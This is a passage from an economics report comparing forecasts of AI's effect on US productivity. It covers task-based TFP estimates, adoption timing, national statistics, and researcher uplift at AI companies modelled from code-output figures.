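The table repeats the calculation for broader definitions of the occupation. The last column uses a time saving of 33%, which matches the 50% output gain estimated earlier for agents.

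| Workers | Total pay | Share of wages | TFP gain, 21% saving | TFP gain, 33% saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | $250 billion | 2.3% | 0.26% | 0.41% |
| Also programmers, testers, web developers and web designers | $301 billion | 2.8% | 0.31% | 0.49% |
| All computer occupations | $580 billion | 5.3% | 0.60% | 0.95% |

The last row is too broad for a coding tool because it includes support staff and network administrators. The first row leaves out scientists, analysts and others who write code as part of another job. The survey behind it also leaves out the income of self-employed people, employers' spending on benefits and many bonuses. Using the 2.3% as a share of all labour income assumes that developers get a similar share of this missing income.

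For agents, the calculation needs two further deductions. If a 50% rise in pull requests leads to only 20% more released software, the useful time saving is 17% and the TFP gain is 0.2%. Then there is the cost of the tools. The firm in the study by He and colleagues was spending over $10,000 a year per developer on Claude Code by April 2026, about 7% of the average US developer's pay. If every employer spent that much, each unit of released software would cost 1.07/1.2 = 0.89 of what it did before, and the gain would shrink to about 0.13%. (If the full 50% reached users, it would be about 0.35%.)

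So the coding agents of spring 2026 probably raise the level of US TFP by between 0.1% and 0.4% through developers' existing work. This is a one-time gain compared with the tools developers had in 2024.

### Is coding typical of office work?

The broad calculation gives a gain of 0.52%, twice the narrow calculation's 0.26%, because it assumes that AI affects 4.6% of the economy instead of 2.3%. Which one a forecaster chooses depends on what she thinks the trials are evidence of.

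The broad version makes sense if she sees them as a sample of what language models do for skilled office workers. The company result is in line with the other experiments, whose results range from 14% more customer issues resolved to 40% less time spent writing. Many office jobs also look at least as suitable for AI as programming. Arnon estimates that AI could automate about 63% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, 68% in business and finance, and 75% in office administration.

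There are also good reasons to treat coding as a special case. Acemoglu argues that AI learns best where success is easy to measure, and developers can test a program within seconds, much faster than anyone can test a marketing plan. People also use AI disproportionately for computer work. Developers and other computer specialists earn only about 5% of US wages, but Anthropic (2026) reports that computer and mathematical tasks made up about a third of conversations on Claude.ai in November 2025 and nearly half of the traffic from businesses that build Claude into their own software.

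Results for coding agents are even harder to extend to other work than results for autocomplete, because the agents edit and run code. A lawyer or a nurse would need quite different tools to get a comparable gain. For agents, an estimate limited to programming is therefore the better starting point, with separate estimates for other occupations.

A forecaster can combine the two versions, provided she doesn't count developers twice. With Acemoglu's inputs, developers account for at most 0.5% of the economy (2.3% × 23%) out of his 4.6%. Removing them leaves 4.1%, which at his cost saving of 14.4% adds 0.59% to TFP. Adding 0.26% for developers, nearly all of whom now use AI, gives a total of 0.85%.

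Acemoglu's 4.6% also looks low by now. Developers alone earn half that share of all wages, and he meant the figure to cover every occupation until the mid-2030s.

### Why other forecasts are higher

Arnon's forecast for the Penn Wharton Budget Model uses Acemoglu's formula but is higher than Acemoglu's, mainly because Arnon counts 40% of work as exposed instead of 20%. Both start from ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, who sorted tasks into five levels. Acemoglu counts only the top two, where AI could do at least 90% of a task. Arnon also counts the middle level, where AI could do 50% to 90%.

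The disagreement comes from the score that Eloundou and colleagues gave each level. The middle level's score is 0.5. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took this to mean that AI could do half the work, which fell just short of his cut-off. Arnon's reading fits the original definition better. Using 40% in Acemoglu's calculation doubles the result to 1.3%.

Arnon's initial cost saving of 25% is slightly lower than Acemoglu's 27%, so it explains none of the initial difference. It matters later, because Arnon assumes that the saving grows to 40% and that the affected share of GDP rises from just under 10% to about 15%. With Acemoglu's labour share, those inputs imply a gain of 0.15 × 0.40 × 0.535 = 3.2%, close to the 3.7% that Arnon projects for 2075.

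*Miracle or Myth?* (2024), by the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief, estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth over ten years, four to nine times Acemoglu's figure. They assume a gain of about 30% per task, close to his. Their estimate is higher mostly because they count more tasks as exposed and assume faster adoption in their higher scenarios.

In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel apply Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the evidence. They get a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate, and a range of 0.07 to 1.24. With his cost saving of 14.4%, AI would have to affect 47% of the economy to produce that median. Even with the 55.8% labour saving from the laboratory trial of Copilot, the share would have to be 23%, five times his. So most of the gap must come from exposure and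 adoption, whatever saving they chose.

Aghion and Bunel's other method assumes that AI will raise growth as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s or computers did in the United States around 2000, which gives 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year. This comparison includes the effects of new products and reorganized firms, which the task method omits. But it assumes that AI is as important as electricity or computers, which is what a forecaster wants to find out.

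### Anthropic's estimate from conversations

In November 2025, Anthropic published an estimate that current AI models could add 1.8% a year to US labour productivity. Its researchers had Claude read 100,000 anonymized conversations from Claude.ai and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI, and how long it took with AI. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 1.4 hours on average without AI, and that AI had cut the time by 80%.

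The researchers matched the conversations to a standard list of work tasks and weighted each task by the working time and wages spent on it. They assumed no gain for tasks that didn't appear in the sample. They also assumed that the whole US economy would adopt AI within ten years and that the models would not improve. The company presents the result as an exercise, not a prediction.

The 1.8% a year corresponds to growth in total factor productivity of about 1.1% a year, or 11% over the decade, which is roughly 16 times Acemoglu's estimate. Most of the difference comes from the gain per task, which is six times his. Universal adoption explains less of it, because the total implies that AI affects only about 11% of paid working time, 2.4 times Acemoglu's 4.6%.

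Part of that gain comes from the choice of formula. If AI cuts a task's time by 80%, people can do it five times as fast. Acemoglu would count this as an 80% saving. Anthropic used the natural logarithm of the speedup, ln 5 ≈ 1.61, which counts the same improvement as 161%. The logarithm is correct if σ is 1, so that people do much more of a task when it takes less time, and Acemoglu's version is correct if they do no more of it. The two formulas nearly agree for small savings, but here using the logarithm doubles the forecast.

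The rest comes from Claude's judgment that the savings were so large. Anthropic tested how well Claude could estimate the length of 1,000 real software jobs, giving it only their titles and descriptions. Claude ranked the jobs by length almost as well as the developers had (a correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, against 0.50). This supports its estimates of how long work takes, but the test did not cover how much time AI saves. Claude also can't see what people do after a conversation ends, so its estimates leave out time spent checking and correcting the results. Anthropic acknowledges this omission and that controlled trials have usually found smaller savings.

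In these figures, developers contribute the most of any occupation, 19% of the total, or about 3.4 percentage points of labour productivity over ten years. To contribute that much while earning only 2.3% of wages, they would have to raise their output per hour by a factor of more than four (3.4/2.3 ≈ 1.5 in logarithms, and e^1.5 ≈ 4.5). The company trials found a factor of 1.26, and studies of the agents of spring 2026 suggest about 1.5.

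Anthropic has since lowered the estimate from 1.8 percentage points to between 1.0 and 1.2 to account for tasks at which Claude fails, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. The estimate falls further when the researchers account for essential tasks that AI can't speed up.

Anthropic (2026) found that success falls as tasks get longer. According to The Decoder, the success rate drops below 50% for tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours in one set of data. On Claude.ai, where users can correct the model as they go, it stays above 50% until tasks reach about 19 hours. Claude also judged which tasks succeeded, so adjusting for failures removes one source of error but doesn't add an outside check. The conversations took place just before the release of Opus 4.5, and newer models probably fail less often.

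### A percentage that can't be a saving

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) shows how an input to a forecast can be wrong even when no one has misjudged AI's abilities. The paper starts from an experiment in which people did consulting, data analysis and management tasks with AI models of different strengths. It assumes that the time per task will keep falling by 8% a year as models improve, and projects an average productivity gain of 175.1% over the next decade.

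The paper then multiplies 19.9% of tasks by 175.1% and by a labour share of 57%, which comes to about 20% of GDP. But 175.1% is an output gain, and Acemoglu's formula uses a saving. The equivalent saving is 1.751/2.751 = 64%, which lowers the result to 7.2%. The calculation also omits the share of exposed tasks that are worth automating. Using Acemoglu's figure of 23% for that share lowers the result further, to 1.7%.

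The projected improvement in AI thus raises Acemoglu's 0.66% to 1.7%, and the two changes in method then raise it to 20%. Dropping the 23% is defensible, given how cheaply firms can now apply AI to new tasks. Using the unconverted 175.1% is harder to defend, because it would be right only if demand for the cheaper tasks were very elastic (σ = 2).

| Forecast | TFP gain over about ten years | Main reason it exceeds Acemoglu's |
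|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.66% | |
| Arnon | 1.5% | Twice as much work exposed |
| Filippucci and colleagues | 2.5–6% | More work exposed, faster adoption |
| Aghion and Bunel, median | 7% | Much larger share of the economy affected |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | 11% | 80% time saving, entered as a logarithm |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 20% (GDP) | Output gain used as a saving, 23% step omitted |

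A better coding trial can improve the estimate of the gain per task, but it cannot settle these differences because it cannot show how many tasks in the rest of the economy AI will affect.

### What the method leaves out

All the task-based forecasts start from the work people do today and estimate how much cheaper AI will make it. Critics object that this misses the main way technologies raise living standards. Anthropic's researchers make the same point about their own estimate, noting that the largest gains from electricity and computing came from reorganizing production rather than speeding up old tasks.

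Acemoglu accepts that new tasks and products could raise productivity more than the savings he counts, but says nobody knows what they will be. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he asks which applications will change how people work. He also warns of harmful new products, such as deepfakes, manipulative advertising and automated cyberattacks. Drawing on a study of social media, he estimates that revenue of $53 per user a month came with $19 of harm. In a very speculative example, AI raises GDP by 2% while making people 0.72% worse off.

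The warning is about welfare, so it doesn't help someone forecasting tax revenue, because a deepfake subscription counts like any other sale. His point that we don't know the size of the gain is stronger, but that is no reason to set it to zero. A forecast that does so is best read as an estimate of one channel.

Cheaper software raises a different problem, because software is also an investment good that firms in every industry use to produce other things. Hulten's theorem already covers the direct benefit. If a bank pays less for its payment system, the saving is on developers' pay, so the 0.26% already includes it. The theorem leaves out the further gains when firms respond by buying more software and automating things that weren't worth automating before.

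Acemoglu's GDP figures include some extra investment, but he leaves out any improvement in tasks that machines already do. He argues that generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. That is reasonable for a chatbot that drafts letters, but developers can use coding agents to improve the software that runs those automated tasks. For the tools in the company trials, leaving out this improvement is probably the most important omission. Its size depends on whether firms spend more or less on software in total as the price falls, that is, on whether σ is above or below 1.

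Faster innovation could matter more than anything else on the list because it could raise the growth rate of output, not just its level. Acemoglu left it out because he thought large-scale changes to science were unlikely within ten years. He made that judgment in 2024, and it is now the part of his argument most open to doubt.

Economists whose models include research disagree about how much AI would speed up growth. According to the literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which AI can automate both production and research, but growth speeds up only slowly because the tasks left to people hold back the rest. Davidson and colleagues find that growth could accelerate without limit despite these bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough. The weak links between writing code and finishing software therefore also determine how much AI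 can speed up research, but the company trials provide no evidence about how strong those links are in research.

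## Setting the timing and checking against national data

The totals in the last section are one-time gains in the level of productivity, but people who set budgets and interest rates need a figure for each year. To calculate one, a forecaster has to assume how fast firms will adopt the tools and whether the tools will improve in the meantime. These assumptions can change the annual figure far more than replacing the trials' 26% with 20%. The forecaster can then compare the result with national statistics, although these can only be used to test forecasts of much larger gains than coding alone is likely to produce.

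### Spreading a gain over the years

The simplest method spreads the total gain evenly over the years that adoption takes. The table shows the result in percentage points of growth a year.

| Total gain in TFP | Over 3 years | Over 5 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26% (trial result, developers only) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.52% (trial result, broad office work) | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
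| 1.5% (Arnon, by 2035) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 7% (Aghion and Bunel, median) | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

Once adoption is complete, the contribution to growth drops to zero. A boost of 0.17 percentage points a year for three years and one of 0.05 points a year for ten both add up to about 0.5 points, so an annual figure means little without the number of years it covers.

Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve instead of rising this evenly. It starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Suppose firms take ten years to go from 10% adoption to 90% along a standard (logistic) curve. The first of those years brings about 5% of the total gain and the fastest year about 11%. Multiplying the first year's gain by ten would give only about half the total, so small gains in early data are compatible with a fairly large eventual gain.

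Developers are much further along this curve than other workers, since nearly all of them were using coding agents by mid-2026, about a year and a half after interactive agents appeared. If agents add 0.1% to 0.4% to TFP through developers' existing work, most of that gain has probably arrived within two years, adding 0.05 to 0.2 percentage points a year to TFP growth. The gain will soon stop adding to growth unless the tools improve or developers give them more work.

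### The Penn Wharton path

Arnon multiplies Acemoglu's formula by an adoption rate, which he bases on four earlier technologies. He dates each from its first mass-market product: the IBM PC in 1981, the Netscape browser in 1995, Amazon's cloud storage in 2006 and the iPhone in 2007. Typically, 40% to 50% of workers were using the technology after ten years. He applies the adoption pattern these technologies share to generative AI, starting with ChatGPT in 2022.

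On this path, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027, 0.18 in 2030 and about 0.2 at the peak in 2032. The boost falls to about 0.1 points by the end of the 2030s and eventually to just under 0.04. If the 2026 figure lies halfway between those for 2025 and 2027, AI will have raised TFP by only about 0.06% in total by the end of 2026. If the forecast is right, the national data should show almost no effect so far.

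Early adoption has been somewhat faster than the historical pattern. Arnon cites a survey in which 26% of US workers used generative AI at work in the second half of 2024. But his formula requires the share of suitable *tasks* for which firms use AI, and such surveys count a worker who asks a chatbot one question a week as a user. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. The rapid spread of chatbots is therefore weak evidence that the gain will arrive ahead of schedule.

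The permanent 0.04 points come from a different assumption, that industries more exposed to AI will become a larger part of the economy. Arnon expects this to raise growth because those industries also tend to have faster productivity growth. But this shift is the opposite of Baumol's cost disease, and most of the evidence Baqaee and Farhi reviewed supports Baumol, so the permanent boost is probably the least secure part of the forecast.

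### Tools that keep improving

A better tool helps everyone who already uses it. Suppose AI can affect 10% of the economy, labour makes up 53.5% of costs, and adoption rises from 50% to 55% in a year. If the labour saving stays at 25%, that year's contribution is 0.10 × 0.535 × 0.05 × 0.25, or about 0.07 percentage points. If the saving also rises to 27%, the contribution is 0.13 points, so the small improvement in the tool adds nearly as much as the new users do.

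Arnon's forecast already includes some improvement. He assumes that the labour saving and the affected share of GDP will both grow, which multiplies the long-run gain by 2.4. More than half of his final total therefore depends on changes that had not happened when he made the forecast.

For developers, better tools now matter more than wider adoption, but the gain from doing their existing work more efficiently is limited. Developers earn 2.3% of wages, and labour's share of income is 0.535, so by Hulten's theorem even a 100% saving on their labour would raise TFP by only 0.023 × 0.535 = 1.2%. Over ten years, that is 0.12 percentage points a year. The gain could be a few times larger if companies responded by buying much more software. A forecaster who expects coding agents to add one percentage point a year to growth must therefore be counting new uses for software or faster innovation.

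*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the largest survey of what economists expect, explicitly allows for improving AI capabilities. The survey covered economists, AI experts, the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). Each respondent gave an overall forecast and separate forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses all freelance software engineers and can compress years of research into months or days.

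The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. The table shows their median forecasts of annual growth over five-year periods.

| | Late 2020s | Late 2040s |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, overall forecast | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| GDP, rapid AI progress | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| TFP, overall forecast | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| TFP, rapid AI progress | 2.0% | 2.5% |

TFP has recently grown about 1% a year, so the overall forecast for the late 2020s is only about 0.2 points higher, close to what Arnon projects for 2030. Economists said they were cautious mainly because electricity and the personal computer took decades to affect productivity. They also cited an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of chips and energy.

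The survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* ran from October 2025 to February 2026, so respondents had not seen most of 2026's models. Updating their views on AI progress might change their forecasts less than expected. If we treat the medians as averages, raising the chance of the rapid scenario from 14% to 50% would lift the economists' forecast for annual GDP growth in the late 2020s from 2.5% to only about 2.8%. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes concerned how highly capable AI would affect the economy, rather than how soon it would exist. Even in the rapid scenario, economists' typical 80% range for annual GDP growth in the late 2040s was 1% to 7%.

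The Budget Lab at Yale used the survey for its fiscal scenarios. In the scenario Axios describes, five years of 2.5% productivity growth leave productivity about 3.5% above its recent trend. That is more than twice the gain Arnon projects by 2035, although his figure is for TFP. If employment holds up, the federal deficit in 2035 is 3.7% of GDP instead of 6.2%. The survey's median forecast for *GDP* growth is also 2.5%, but GDP growth includes any growth in hours worked, so the two figures match only if total hours stay flat.

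### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics can miss a gain that has already begun. A firm that adopts an important new technology usually has to retrain staff and redesign how they work. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that this effort is an investment, because it makes the firm more productive later, but national accounts mostly don't count it as output. Measured productivity therefore dips or stagnates at first and then rises steeply, like the letter J.

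Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million a year. Ten of them spend a year reorganizing the business around AI, and sales fall to $9 million, so measured productivity drops 10%. But if the new organization is worth the $1 million it cost, the firm has still produced $10 million of value. The next year all 100 do their normal work, and the better organization lifts sales to $10.5 million. Measured productivity rises 17%, but true output has risen only 5%, and part of that is the return on the earlier investment.

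These errors can be large and last a long time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting such investments in research, software and computer hardware would have put US TFP 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. On that estimate, the official figures understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates, more than Arnon's peak effect for AI.

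Electric motors are the classic case. Early factories had one large engine that drove every machine through belts. As Rinehart (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate, electricity made a different kind of factory possible, but only if manufacturers were willing to redesign their plants, which took decades.

The J-curve also makes it easy to excuse a failed forecast. Fruits and Stout (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, point out that flat national figures could mean either that AI's gains are modest or that firms are still adjusting. A forecaster who relies on the J-curve should therefore look for the investment it assumes, in the time staff spend on training and redesign. Autocomplete required little of either, so its gains should have appeared quickly. The theory fits agents better, since teams have had to reorganize code review around them.

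### The record so far

US output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. It has grown 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

Some economists think AI contributed to this improvement. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports Erik Brynjolfsson's view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 and that the economy is moving into the J-curve's "harvest phase". The data since then have not shown a further acceleration. Productivity grew 2.1% over the latest year, slightly below the average since 2019. If the economy is in a harvest phase, the J-curve theory also implies that measured growth overstates the true improvement.

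The timing is a bigger problem for this view. Syverson (2026), who developed the J-curve with Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, dates the faster growth to mid-2022, before ChatGPT's release, when investment in AI was still small. Americans were also changing jobs and starting businesses more often as the pandemic eased. Syverson concludes that AI was probably not the only initial cause, though it may be contributing now. Carollo and colleagues attribute the faster growth mostly to factors that predate generative AI.

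Comparing industries can help separate AI's effect from nationwide changes, such as the end of the pandemic, that affect all industries to some extent. Syverson found that industries with more AI adoption tended to have a larger pickup in their contribution to productivity growth, but chance could explain the pattern. Retail weakens the correlation most because it improved sharply with little AI. Excluding retail more than doubles the correlation, but Syverson warns against dropping an industry just because it doesn't fit the pattern. Even a clear correlation wouldn't show whether AI raised productivity or whether industries that were already more productive bought more AI.

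### Data centres and productivity

AI can raise GDP before it makes workers more productive, because companies spend money on data centres. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimates this effect with the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. About 1 percentage point of that went on imports, which do not count towards US GDP, so the extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

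Adding the rise in share prices that accompanied the boom brings the total to about 0.6%. Furman leaves any productivity gains from AI out of this estimate and calls the signs of them "debatable and not large". If construction and share prices both fell back, the model implies that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year.

Agents are estimated to have added about as much to GDP through developers' existing work as construction did, and at about the same time. Crediting the whole AI-related rise in GDP to better tools would therefore overstate the tools' effect, probably by a factor of two or more. Output per hour is a better guide than GDP because construction also creates jobs, which raises hours worked along with output.

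### Why a coding gain is hard to see

Suppose annual productivity growth varies by about one percentage point, up or down, for reasons unrelated to AI. Averaging over several years reduces this noise, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of years. A forecaster would need about 400 years of data to tell a 0.1-point boost from chance, but only about four years for a one-point boost.

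National data can therefore test the highest forecasts within a few years, but they can't distinguish Acemoglu's estimate from Arnon's, let alone show whether the true effect in the company trials was 6% or 46%.

A single quarter is even less informative. Statisticians express quarterly growth as an annual rate, which multiplies any error by about four. If they underestimate hours worked in one quarter by 0.1%, annualized productivity growth comes out 0.4 percentage points too high, twice Arnon's peak effect. Revisions are often larger than that. The growth rate for the second quarter of 2026 was revised from 1.4% to 2.1% within months.

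A single good quarter can be misleading. For the third quarter of 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first put annualized growth at 4.9%, and the bureau later raised it to 5.2% after finding that people had worked fewer hours than it thought. At that pace, output per hour would have been about 5% higher a year later, but it rose by only 2.1%. Together with data for one new quarter, the same revisions raised average growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. That increase is as large as the biggest effect Arnon expects AI to have in any year.

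Software that companies write for themselves is also hard to measure in the accounts. Highfill and Samuels (2026) note in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* that the US accounts have no separate line for AI. Statisticians count a company's own software as investment, but it has no sale price, so they value it at what it cost to make, mostly developers' pay. If a bank spends $10 million on its developers and agents help them write 20% more software, the accounts still record about $10 million. Adjusting for inflation reveals the gain only if the price index reflects that software has become cheaper to make. Otherwise the gain appears later, if the new software lowers the bank's other costs.

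### What firms and workers report

Researchers can use surveys to look for gains where people use AI. For *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at US firms. The executives reported that AI had raised productivity, and they expected larger gains. The measured gains were smaller than the executives perceived. They may be misjudging the effect, as the developers in METR's first trial did, or the benefits may take time to appear in sales figures.

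The gains these firms reported came mainly from innovation and higher demand rather than lower costs. If that holds more widely, the task-based forecasts leave out much of AI's effect, because they include only cost savings. A forecaster also can't add the executives' figures to a cost saving from the coding trials, because the two measure different things.

Evidence from workers is mixed. Fruits and Stout describe a study that linked Danish workers' use of ChatGPT to official records in 11 exposed occupations and found essentially no effect on earnings or hours through 2024. A US study they cite found small positive effects on wages, with 36% of workers using generative AI by December 2025. Neither result is strong evidence about productivity, because an employee who finishes a report in half the time may start another or take a longer break, and her pay may stay the same either way. The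 Danish data also end before coding agents came into wide use.

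## From coding output to researcher output at AI companies

Forecasters of AI progress need an estimate of researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's useful output. They can't get one directly from the company trials. Microsoft's developers used autocomplete on ordinary commercial software in 2022, whereas staff at Anthropic and OpenAI use agents built on unreleased models to develop new AI systems, and know these tools better than almost anyone.

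Coding is only part of a researcher's job at an AI company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a list by the research group Epoch AI that divides AI research into six kinds of work: deciding what to pursue, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analyzing results, and communicating them. The trials counted only output from the building stage. The AI companies' own data cover the people and tools that the forecast is about, but don't come from randomized trials.

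### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that its engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat since 2021 but began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged lines. Most of the increase is recent. According to Kwa, output per person was 2.5 times its earlier level at the end of 2025 and 5.8 times that level in early 2026.

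Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. The company says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, so staff have no obvious reason to pad their code. But some of the code is for work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, for example, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years.

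Anthropic also polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's best model as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. That wording should exclude most of the extra work people took on only because they had AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases. Later polls produced much higher numbers. According to The Indian Express, the average of 12 that METR collected in October was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with another model, Claude Mythos 5.

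### What OpenAI's agents finish, and what they cost

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports that code shipped per active contributor at OpenAI is several times what it was before 2025. OpenAI considers such counts hard to interpret because nobody knows how they relate to research progress. Among researchers who ran experiments, the number of experiments per person also reached a record in August 2026, but the company had much more computing power by then, which would allow more experiments even without agents.

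In a November update, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and the company warns that changes in what they delegate may explain part of the rise, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

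How much AI agents raise a researcher's output depends on the time she spends instructing and checking them, as well as on their success rate. Suppose a researcher gives agents ten tasks that would each take her three hours. She spends half an hour per task on instructions and checking, and does the failed ones herself. With a 46% success rate she needs 5 + 5.4 × 3 = 21.2 hours instead of 30, so she completes this kind of work about 42% faster. With a 23% success rate she needs 28.1 hours, a gain of only 7%. Doubling the success rate raises the gain sixfold in this example, because the time spent on instructions and checking stays the same.

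Naam reads the data sceptically in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculating that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Agents this unreliable couldn't run a research project alone, but they can still save a lot of time on much longer tasks if a person can spot failures quickly. Researchers also often step in before an agent fails. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September data involved at least one human intervention.

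OpenAI's researchers use far more AI than developers elsewhere. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, up from about $600 in mid-August, and the 90th percentile was $23,000. The firm that He and colleagues studied was spending $856 per developer per *month* on Claude Code in April. Agents at OpenAI ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). But spending and running time are inputs, and both would rise just as fast if researchers left agents working on ideas of little value.

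A survey of 101 OpenAI research staff comes closer to measuring value. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. If 60% of a team with agents is as productive as the whole team without them, the agents multiply each person's output by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The true factor could be lower, because losing a tool is especially disruptive for people who have reorganized their work around it. It could also be higher if respondents imagined falling back on older agents instead of none.

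### Kwa's calculation

In July 2026 Kwa used Anthropic's eightfold figure to estimate researcher uplift. He starts with a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Suppose a researcher spent a share β of her time coding before AI. If AI multiplies the amount of code she produces by M and the amount of everything else she does stays the same, her research output rises by a factor of M^β.

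Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable. Eight times the code then gives an uplift of √8 = 2.83. The 26% gain in the company trials gives √1.26 = 1.12, and the ends of its confidence interval give 1.03 and 1.21. So a laboratory with only the autocomplete of 2022 might have got about 12% more research from its researchers. The estimate of 1.8 for the combined effect of autocomplete and agents at ordinary companies gives 1.34.

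He acknowledges that β is very uncertain and that a fuller analysis should vary it. The table varies β for four values of M. The two middle rows allow for problems with the line count, discussed below.

| Increase in code | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26 (company trials) | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 (Anthropic, without padding or low-value code) | 1.32 | 1.58 | 1.90 |
| 4.4 (Anthropic, corrected for wordy code) | 1.56 | 2.09 | 2.81 |
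| 8 (Anthropic, as reported) | 1.87 | 2.83 | 4.29 |

If researchers spent only 30% of their time coding, even the uncorrected figure gives an uplift below 2. Anthropic could narrow this range with little effort by estimating how its staff spent their time in 2023.

The formula can also be used to check the March poll. Code output per person was then 5.8 times the old level, which with β = 0.5 gives an uplift of 2.4. The reported fourfold gain would also require researchers to have done 2.8 times as much non-coding work (√(5.8 × 2.8) ≈ 4), which seems unlikely, so the poll probably overstated the gain.

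### Why the elasticity hardly matters here

Cobb-Douglas assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other research work, is exactly 1. Kwa's more general model allows any value, and lets researchers move their time to whatever is most useful. It has two equations:

U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

U is researcher uplift, and g is the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding. M can differ from g because people may spend more or less time coding once it gets faster. Since Anthropic published M but not g, Kwa picks a value of σ and solves for U and g.

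With σ = 0.5, for example, eight times the code requires a coding speedup of 23.3. The first equation then gives [0.5 × 23.3^(−0.5) + 0.5]^(−2) = 0.6036^(−2) = 2.74, or 2.75 if the speedup is not rounded first. As a check, the second equation gives √23.3 × √2.75 = 8 times the code.

The first four columns below are Kwa's results. The last column shows what the uplift would be if 8 were the coding speedup g instead of the increase in code M.

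| σ | Implied coding speedup | Time still spent coding | Uplift from 8 times the code | Uplift from an 8-fold speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 | 2.8 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 70% | 2.86 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 | 5.7 |

When σ is low, extra code adds little to research output unless researchers also do more of their other work. They would write eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would also leave them much more time for everything else. When σ is high, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speedup is enough to produce the same amount of code. The two effects almost cancel out.

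Kwa prefers counts of output to measurements of speed because a count already reflects how people chose to spend their time, which is some evidence of what the code was worth to them. Someone who knew only that coding had become eight times faster would have to guess σ, and could get an uplift anywhere from 2 to almost 6.

The near-perfect cancellation is a coincidence, as Kwa points out. For σ close to 1, the effect of σ on the logarithm of uplift is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, which is zero when M is e², or about 7.4. Anthropic's figure was very close to that in the second quarter of 2026. If code output reached 30 times the old level, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.5 with σ = 0.5 and 8.5 with σ = 2, so forecasters can't rely on the shortcut for long.

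### How much of the code counts?

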